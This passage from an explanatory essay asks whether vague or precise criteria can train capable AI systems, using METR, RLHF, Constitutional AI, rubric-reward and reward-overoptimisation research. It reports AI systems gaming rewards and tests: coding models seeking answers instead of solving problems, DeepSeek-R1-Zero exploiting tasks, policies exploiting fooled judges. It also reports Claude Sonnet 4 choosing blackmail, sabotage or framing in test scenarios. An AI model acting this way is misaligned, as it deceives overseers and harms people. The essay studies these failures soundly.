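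More data makes things worse when the judge errs systematically. Suppose the shop owner is impressed by charts, and picks the better plan only 40% of the time when the worse one has more charts. After 600 comparisons, the majority will almost certainly favour the worse plan. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes an everyday case, in which most household goods have faults that buyers don't notice, and manufacturers have no reason to fix them because the faults don't affect what people buy. Millions of purchases would not correct this, because the buyers all make the same error.

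A criterion that is merely noisy therefore makes learning harder but not impossible. Vague criteria would make a general system useless only if the people judging its work were close to guessing or shared a bias that nobody corrects.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a direct comparison, because automated tests can check a piece of code and an experienced developer can judge the same code by looser professional standards. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two methods on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025).

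METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that the four would need an average of 26 minutes of repair, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

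All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting errors. These requirements are not especially vague, and programs routinely check formatting. Much of the gap arose because the developers' tests covered only some of the criteria for success, although two of the four submissions also had less clearly defined faults, such as code that was hard to read or maintain.

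METR followed this with a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software and grades each proposed fix, or patch, by running tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing where they came from. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

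The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so they seem to have agreed that most were nearly right but disagreed about whether to accept them. METR adjusted for the rejected human patches by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

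Vague standards explain only part of that difference. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many were rejected for functional errors, such as failing to fix the underlying problem. Better tests might have caught these errors. The agents also had only one attempt at each patch and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old.

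If training on checkable rewards improved only the part of the work that programs can check, the gap between the two kinds of score would grow. METR found it growing by 9.6 points a year. But when METR counted only models that led the field on release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of growth.

Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the abilities of leading models. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, summarises OpenAI's reasons as contamination (models had already seen some of the problems in training) and faulty test design. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks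 AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

METR had looked for the same fault and found it in only one of 27 problems. Both results can be right, because OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, and bad tests are a common reason for such failures.

An exact criterion can also rank results poorly. A faulty test returns the same wrong verdict every time, so the error is systematic and does not average out. People had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests, but many remained. The argument assumes that vague criteria rank badly and clear ones rank well, but the contrast is much weaker in practice.

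### Work that no program can mark

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project came with a brief and a professional's finished work. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The researchers had first tried rubrics, or lists of points to grade against, but found that work could satisfy every point and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

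The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues take the reviewers' 94.4% agreement rate as a sign of reliability, but it is weak evidence, because two reviewers who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The reviewers' comparisons between two agents' work are better evidence. Reviewers could prefer either version or call a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They preferred opposite versions in only 5.9% of cases.

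Scores have since risen quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that eight months later Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes some of the gain to better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Even the best agent still fails on about five projects in six. But the definition of acceptable work did not get any clearer in those eight months, so vagueness alone can't explain the earlier agents' 2.5%.

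The early successes also fit poorly with the argument, since most came in creative work, where criteria are vaguest. Agents matched or beat professionals on some logos, advertisements, sound effects for a retro video game, and recordings that combined voice and music. They also did well on written reports and interactive charts. Many of the failures, by contrast, were obvious. Nearly 18% of submissions had corrupt or unusable files, about 36% were incomplete, and one kind of failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. But the most common complaint was poor quality, at about 46%.

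On GDPval, experts compared work by AI models and professionals without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. It did particularly well on appearance, including layout and formatting, which people find hard to define. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

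Neither benchmark covers the vaguest work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. GDPval's prompts include the full context of each task, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut much of it. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with a client, working in a team, or waiting for results (as in improving a website's search ranking), all of which are part of running a shop.

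### Vagueness or difficulty

Freelance projects are long as well as hard to grade automatically, and their length might explain the failures. The projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. The human patches in METR's 2026 study changed about 17 lines of code on average. If an agent does better on the patches, the reason may be clear tests or fewer steps at which it can go wrong.

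Task length matters by itself. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks got longer. The same kind of expert judged all of these tasks by the same kind of comparison, so a switch from exact to loose grading can't explain the decline. Longer tasks may also tend to have vaguer criteria, but the GDPval results can be explained without assuming that.

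METR's comparisons avoid the problem because each patch received both verdicts, so task length was the same for both. The difference between the scores must therefore come from the criteria. But the reasons for rejection were mostly missing tests, missing documentation, broken features and untidy code, and a stricter automatic check could catch at least some of these. The rejections show that the tests were incomplete, but they don't show that nobody can tell good code from bad.

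A more direct test would compare tasks that take equally long but differ in how much experts agree about the quality of the results. Reconciling a month of accounts and designing a brochure might each take a day, but experts would surely agree more often about the accounts. If vagueness is the obstacle, agents should do worse on the brochure. Patwardhan and colleagues break their results down by sector, occupation, file type and duration, but a breakdown by how often the graders agreed would be more useful here. The successes with logos and sound effects suggest that vagueness may matter little for short creative jobs, although those jobs were a small and unrepresentative group.

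### From "badly" to "useless"

A system that does a job badly most of the time can still be worth using if its failures are cheap to spot. Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for review, H the time the expert would need without the model, and w the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the professional's. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109, while GPT-5 took about 4 or 5 minutes. The expert saves time whenever w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28%.

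GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed the expert down. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made the expert about 1.12 times as fast, a modest gain. This estimate is cautious because it counts every losing result as wasted, while other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but not as good as the professional's. It is also generous in leaving out the harm serious errors could do, since the experts rated roughly 3% of the losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

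A vague criterion can make a system useless in this calculation by increasing review time. If reviewing the work took as long as doing it, the expert would save nothing even with a model that always won. The shop owner can judge a window sign in seconds, so a system that produces nine bad signs for every good one still helps her. A five-year plan may take her almost as long to assess as to write, so even a system that consistently wrote good plans would save her little time.

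## Training on human and model judgement instead of a written reward

A model can learn from people's choices without a definition of good work. This is the main reply to the argument that vague criteria make a general system useless. When the shop owner sorts her window signs by quality, she produces training data. No developer could afford to have an expert review every attempt a model makes in training, but a reward model can learn from expert judgements of a small sample and score the rest.

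### From comparisons to a reward

In preference learning, the method behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two attempts at the same task and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model to give scores that predict these choices well, and use those scores to train the original model.

To turn scores into predicted choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

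P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two attempts. Suppose the reward model scores one window sign 3.7 and another 2.6. The difference is 1.1, so the model predicts that the owner will pick the first sign with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) ≈ 1/1.33 ≈ 75%. If she picks it nine times out of ten, fitting the model to her choices widens the difference to about 2.2. If she picks each sign equally often, the difference shrinks to zero. The reward model can therefore learn from her choices even if she sometimes contradicts herself.

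*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work for goals that were "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". In the experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long. The person could prefer one clip, call them equally good or say that they could not be compared. The reward model scored each moment, and the formula predicted the person's choice from each clip's total. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. This capped every prediction at 95%, which limited how much a careless click could distort the scores.

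The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a simulated robot, called Hopper, that learned to do backflips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could consistently flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers did not know how to write a reward function for this by hand, but they could see which of two clips looked more like a backflip.

To compare the learned reward with the true one, the researchers also used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the system during training. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a program, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. They suggest the learned reward helped by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to a reward later, which would make delayed rewards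 easier to learn from.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People can easily judge a backflip from a two-second clip, but the shop owner could hardly judge from one whether a supplier contract was wise.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

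Developers can also replace many of the human judges with a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, one model uses written principles to compare pairs of responses, and a reward model (also called a preference model) learns from its choices. Developers can make the principles as vague or as detailed as they like, so they can test directly how much the wording matters.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran such a test on models that are now several generations old. They wrote detailed principles against five traits, such as stating a desire for power or for self-preservation, and compared them with the general instruction to do what is best for humanity. They expressed the general instruction as nine questions with much the same meaning, one of which asked which response "someone who deeply loves humanity" would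 prefer. In the most closely controlled comparison, they trained two preference models on the same questions and responses and changed only the principles.

The general instruction worked slightly less well than the detailed principles at detecting the five traits. Its weakest result was for insistence on a self-identity, where the preference model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. But on ordinary harmful language, a preference model trained with the general instruction on a wider set of questions did better than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For the five traits, the general instruction seemed to work only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Vague instructions may therefore become more useful as models become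 more capable.

The general instruction was not enough by itself to train a good assistant. An assistant trained only on it improved for about 250 steps of reinforcement learning and then became evasive. Adding 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness to the preference model's data fixed this. Human testers then found the assistant as helpful as one trained on specific principles about harm, and nearly as harmless. So the general instruction replaced the specific principles fairly well, but people still had to judge which answers were more helpful. The tests on traits such as the desire for power measured only what the assistants said, which may differ from what they would do.

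The method leaves AI systems to interpret what is good for humanity, which Kundu and colleagues call a potentially huge problem. The interpretation depends on the pretraining data and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which examines the experiment through legal theory, adds that any resulting bias may be hard to see before a system is in use.

In a later experiment at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) tested whether a model learns more from correct actions or from the reasons behind them. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations where it could advance its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which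 the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%.

Anthropic then trained the model on advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The rate was about 1% with this much smaller dataset, but 19% without the rewriting. The model therefore learned more from broad reasons than from examples of the exact behaviour the test looked for. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, and Anthropic was testing its own models. But the result fits the company's stated view, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes, that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and that judgement can adapt to new ones.

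### Rubrics for open-ended answers

A rubric is more detailed than a broad principle, because it lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write rubrics of about seven or eight points for each of some 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A second model then judged whether a response met each point. In the simplest version, the reward is

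r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets point j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the point's weight. With a single point that a program can check, this is the same as a verifiable reward.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential points (weighted 1.0 each), three important points (0.7 each), one optional point (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total of 5.3. A response that failed only the essential point of recommending a safe dose would still earn 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81, though a doctor would probably mark it much lower. The researchers found such fixed weights brittle, and got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating.

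One study tested several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each model started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

| What the judge had when rating a response | Score after training |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
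| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Without a rubric or a reference answer, the judge applied a very vague criterion. Breaking "a good answer" into points helped a lot, and rubrics based on a reference answer helped more. A generic list, with points such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because it left out what mattered for the particular question.

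Some of the gain may come from the similarity between training and evaluation, since HealthBench also grades with rubrics and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids this problem because its answers are either right or wrong. The advantage over ratings without a rubric was smaller there, at most 7% in relative terms, but it suggests that the model had learned more than how to get high scores from its judge.

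By 2026, researchers had applied rubrics to many kinds of work that no program can mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone. Rubrics have also proved useful in mathematics, where they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

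These results count against the premise that vague criteria rank outputs too poorly to train on. They are weaker evidence about full professional work, because rubrics proved inadequate for grading the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which are much larger jobs than answering medical questions of about 45 words.

### Random and wrong rewards

The argument from vague criteria also assumes that training needs a signal that ranks results from worse to better. Some experiments in 2025 seemed to contradict this. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers, then measured its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

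| What earned a reward in training | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave a Qwen model almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. But according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

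The version of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 machine-learning conference traces the effect of random rewards to a bias in group relative policy optimisation. If a coin toss decides which attempts score above the group's average, the pushes in different directions should roughly cancel out over many updates. But the algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability, a step known as clipping, and the limit affects common and rare tokens differently. Suppose the probability may rise by at most a fifth in one update. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a fifth more would exceed 1. Random pushes can therefore strengthen habits the model already has.

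Qwen often wrote out its mathematics in the style of a computer program, without running it, and answers written this way tended to be more accurate. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to more than 90%.

Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised part of the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the Qwen model's accuracy before training was probably underestimated because the test's question format did not suit it. Part of the apparent gain may just be the model getting used to the format.

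Neither explanation covers all the evidence. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that argues the clipping bias is too small to matter and finds gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also benefited from spurious rewards, but only on two kinds of logic task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens. When the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the tokens and rewards were set by coin toss, one OLMo 2 checkpoint's mathematics score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different.

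The studies disagree about the mechanism but mostly agree that much of the improvement comes from something the model already had after pretraining, whether a skill, a habit or a memorised answer. Even correct rewards may work partly this way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training on verifiable rewards changed what models wrote but did not reshape their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

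This weakens the argument from vague criteria, since a poor signal may be enough to bring out an ability from pretraining. But a random reward does not distinguish the habits people want from those they don't. Qwen benefited from its habit of writing mathematics as code, but the same training on random rewards made Llama worse in some experiments. A shop model trained by coin toss might become more careful with money or offer more discounts, depending on which habit was stronger to begin with.

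### When training exploits the judge

A reward model is most reliable on work similar to the examples people compared to train it. Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards whatever the reward model scores highest, and as the system's behaviour changes, it can start producing work that the model scores wrongly. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent such results.

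In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against those proxies and scored the results with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard score rose at first, then fell as optimisation against the proxies continued, a pattern they called overoptimisation.

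*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the true score relative to the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour. The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20, and all of the improvement is gone by a divergence of 148. For any positive a and b, the gains disappear at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Developers can therefore benefit from an imperfect reward model if they stop training early enough, but they need some other measure of quality to know when to stop.

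The 2024 study found a similar curve in methods that train on people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Such a law would help developers decide how many more comparisons to buy before training harder.

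AI judges have cruder faults. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a training run in which one model was supposed to solve mathematics problems and another judged its answers. Over 500 steps, the judge wrongly approved 216 answers, 200 of which were empty. Every problem had a known solution, so the criterion was clear and the fault lay entirely with the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that AI judges can approve meaningless symbols.

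Developers can fix much of this by making judges harder to fool, and both papers describe ways to do so. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, hardening the judge reduced the average number of wrong approvals from 655 to 42 across ten runs. In the run described above, the remaining wrong approvals were for coherent but incorrect mathematics, which is harder to notice than a blank answer.

Also, a judge that seems adequate for one model may fail when developers use it to train a more capable one. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can exploit a judge's error only if it is capable enough to produce the output that triggers the error. In one experiment it reviews, Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to exploit a faulty reward even when researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did.

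### Where the specification goes

A learned reward saves people from writing a formula, but someone still has to choose the judges, examples and instructions. Christiano and colleagues gave their paid judges a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For a simulated robot called Ant, they asked the judges to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". With that instruction, which became part of the objective, human comparisons trained the robot better than comparisons from a program that always selected the clip with the higher true reward.

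Some parts of the objective get decided without anyone choosing them. When a judge could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data, but the reward model still gave both clips a score. Something similar happens with rubrics. For one chemistry question in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven points, so the model that wrote it had to come up with most of them itself. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the rubric rewards an answer that explains how immulcifiers work.

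Developers also can't easily infer the objective from the data, because the same data can support different accounts of it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), two sets of language models each derived a list of principles from the same human preferences. The lists predicted people's choices on new examples with nearly equal accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%). But one list stressed understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other stressed practical matters such as inviting the user to say more and avoiding repetition.

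Written principles are easier to read, but they leave hard cases open. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a constitution telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. Developers who need consistent verdicts may end up writing detailed specifications anyway. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long, in which every rule is meant to settle a borderline case.

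With preference learning, developers specify much of what they want through their choice of judges and data. This is often worthwhile, because people found it far easier to pick the better backflip than to define one. It also fits Drexler's view that training data can define a task implicitly, and extends that view to tasks for which nobody has finished examples. But a judge can only reward what she notices. The shop owner can compare two plans for December, but neither shows her whether the pensioners will still be coming in March. Kutasov and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they used the preference model from Claude's training to select good transcripts. It did worse than a simple filter for whether the assistant had resisted temptation, and they concluded that it was poor at judging how an AI system should behave in such situations.

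## Whether a precise but wrong criterion makes a capable system unsafe

The shop owner could stop judging plans herself and choose a measure of success instead, such as the bank balance after one year. A developer could then train a system on that measure in a simulated shop without asking her anything. The argument that such a system is unsafe has three premises.

1. Any criterion that people can write down for a broad task leaves out something they care about.
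2. A system that optimises the criterion strongly will sacrifice what it leaves out.
3. The more capable the system, the greater the loss.

Suppose a system maximises the balance on the last day of the year. It could put off repairing the fridge, sell the remaining stock without reordering, and wait until the year is over to pay the supplier's invoice. None of this is a mistake by the owner's criterion, because each step raises the year-end balance. A more capable system would find more steps of this kind, including some she would never notice.

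Management scholars and economists made much the same argument long before AI researchers did. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collects cases such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for publishing. In a 1991 mathematical model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bigger bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

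*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose AI agent pursues both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. The agent diverts capacity to that task until the profit lost by diverting one more unit equals the gain in the proxy score. Even an agent that gives profit a lot of weight can therefore divert some capacity.

The safety argument is most convincing for a system guided only by the criterion. An employee on a badly designed bonus scheme usually has other reasons to behave well, such as friendships at work and fear of the law. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that has learned from a huge collection of human writing is guided only by its criterion.

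### Whether a criterion can be complete enough

A criterion can leave something out without doing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse result above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the first result at 1 point and the second at 2.

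They call a proxy hackable if two policies, A and B, exist for which

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

where J is the average total reward a policy earns. In other words, a system could improve its proxy score by switching from B to A and make things worse for the owner.

Very few proxies pass this test once a system can choose at random. Suppose the best and worst ways to run the shop score 100 and 0, both on the proxy and by the owner's own judgment. A third way scores 60 on the proxy but only 40 by her judgment. A policy that tosses a coin at the start of the year and runs the shop in either the best or the worst way averages 50 on both scales, so it scores below the third way on the proxy even though the owner prefers it. The only proxies that avoid every such reversal are those that rank all policies exactly as she would and those that rank them all equal. Skalse and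 colleagues prove a version of this for policies that can't use a single coin toss to coordinate their choices, and their result still holds among only the policies close to the highest proxy score.

The theorem does not apply to the cleaning robot because the robot has only eight fixed sets of rooms to choose from. The researchers prove that for any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, at least one proxy is unhackable without being worthless or equivalent to the true reward. But they also conclude that a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes, if treated as a proxy for everything people value, is always hackable when the system can choose among all policies.

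Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead a system from one policy to the other. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would count as such a reversal, though not a worrying one. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

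*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a more practical standard. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some existing base policy encounters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the resulting test, under which such a proxy is hackable if

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

The bank balance might well pass this test in the corner shop. It would rank many pairs of plans in the wrong order, but the owner would still gain if the system ran the shop better than her current manager. So a criterion can be incomplete but still good enough, and the theorem about perfect rankings doesn't show how often that happens.

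A language model might also fill in much of what a criterion omits. Its training text contains enough about shops for it to infer that an owner who asks for a higher balance doesn't want unpaid suppliers. On this view, nobody has to write a complete criterion if models understand what people mean. *SpecBench* (2026) offers some support. It gives coding agents a specification and visible tests, then uses hidden tests to check whether the whole program works as intended. Weak and strong models both did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, which the researchers attribute to a better grasp of the design that the specification implied. But even the strongest scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

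A model can understand what someone meant and still not act on it, and training can cause this. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a hard coding problem. Fifteen honest attempts fail, and one passes by exploiting a gap in the tests. Only the exploit earns a reward, so training makes it more likely. The reward would be the same even if the model could explain that whoever wrote the tests wanted something else. On an easy problem, the honest attempts would pass too, so the exploit would have little or no advantage.

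This would explain why, in Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), leading coding models often tried to obtain an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Nearly every model tried this even in an environment where the answer was unavailable. Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training, where looking for the answer had worked.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models on identical tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning to reason, exploited the tasks far more often than DeepSeek-V3. Poorer understanding is unlikely to explain the difference, since this kind of training usually makes models better at solving problems. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a model's behavior depends on what training rewarded as well as on what the model understands.

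### When the omitted part suffers

Suppose the shop system divides 100 hours of staff time a week between promotions, which take a hours, and looking after regular customers, which takes b hours. The value to the owner is

V = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 100

The logarithms mean that each extra hour on either activity is worth less than the one before. The system's proxy counts only a.

| Hours on promotions (a) | Hours on regulars (b) | Value to the owner |
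| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

If the shop starts with 10 hours of promotions, every hour the system moves raises both the proxy and the true value until the split is even. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, without limit as b approaches zero. An owner who reviewed the system during the early weeks would conclude that she had chosen a good criterion.

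*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy includes only a smaller number, J, of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up some of a limited budget. The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or grows without bound.

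Write U(s) for the person's utility in state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the states that the budget allows. The theorem concerns the set of states that are both affordable and at least as good as some level u:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

If this set is compact for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds only if the set is compact for every u. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough change to the world in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes the world bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness. The theorem defines utility for all real values of the attributes, including negative ones, so the logarithms above illustrate the result but are not an exact case of it.

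The condition on how far an attribute can fall matters a lot in practice. Suppose the employee's contract reserves 20 hours a week for regular customers. The system then stops at 80 hours of promotions, where the owner's value is about 7.4. This is below the maximum of 7.8 but above the 6.8 she started with, so the incomplete proxy leaves her better off.

Optimisation sacrifices something a criterion omits only if that thing competes with the measured quantity for a shared budget, such as time, and isn't adequately protected. If friendliness takes no extra time, a system can maximise promotions without reducing it.

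One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do without a list of those attributes.

The other remedy is to change the proxy regularly. At each review, the person picks the attributes that would add the most value per unit of resources. When the shop spends 10 hours on promotions, another hour there adds about 1/10 to the owner's value, while another hour with regulars adds 1/90, so she should reward promotions. At 50 hours each, an extra hour adds the same value to either, and she should stop. The method is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes nothing, it changes the world slowly compared with the person's reviews, and the person can still change its objective. If the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest policy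 in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Drexler's reply and Shah's doubt

Drexler disputes the premise that strong optimisation sacrifices whatever people leave out of the objective. He thinks this fear comes from imagining open-ended objectives and plentiful resources. He argues that stronger optimisation makes a system more focused when its task is limited in space, time and scope, and its objective penalises resource use and effects outside the task. Just as a car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers, an AI system optimised for such a task would lose abilities the task doesn't need, because they use computing power, and would have no spare capacity to plan for world domination.

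The staff-hours example shows how charging for resources can help. Suppose the system's objective is still blind to regular customers but subtracts a charge for each hour it uses:

proxy = ln a − 0.025a

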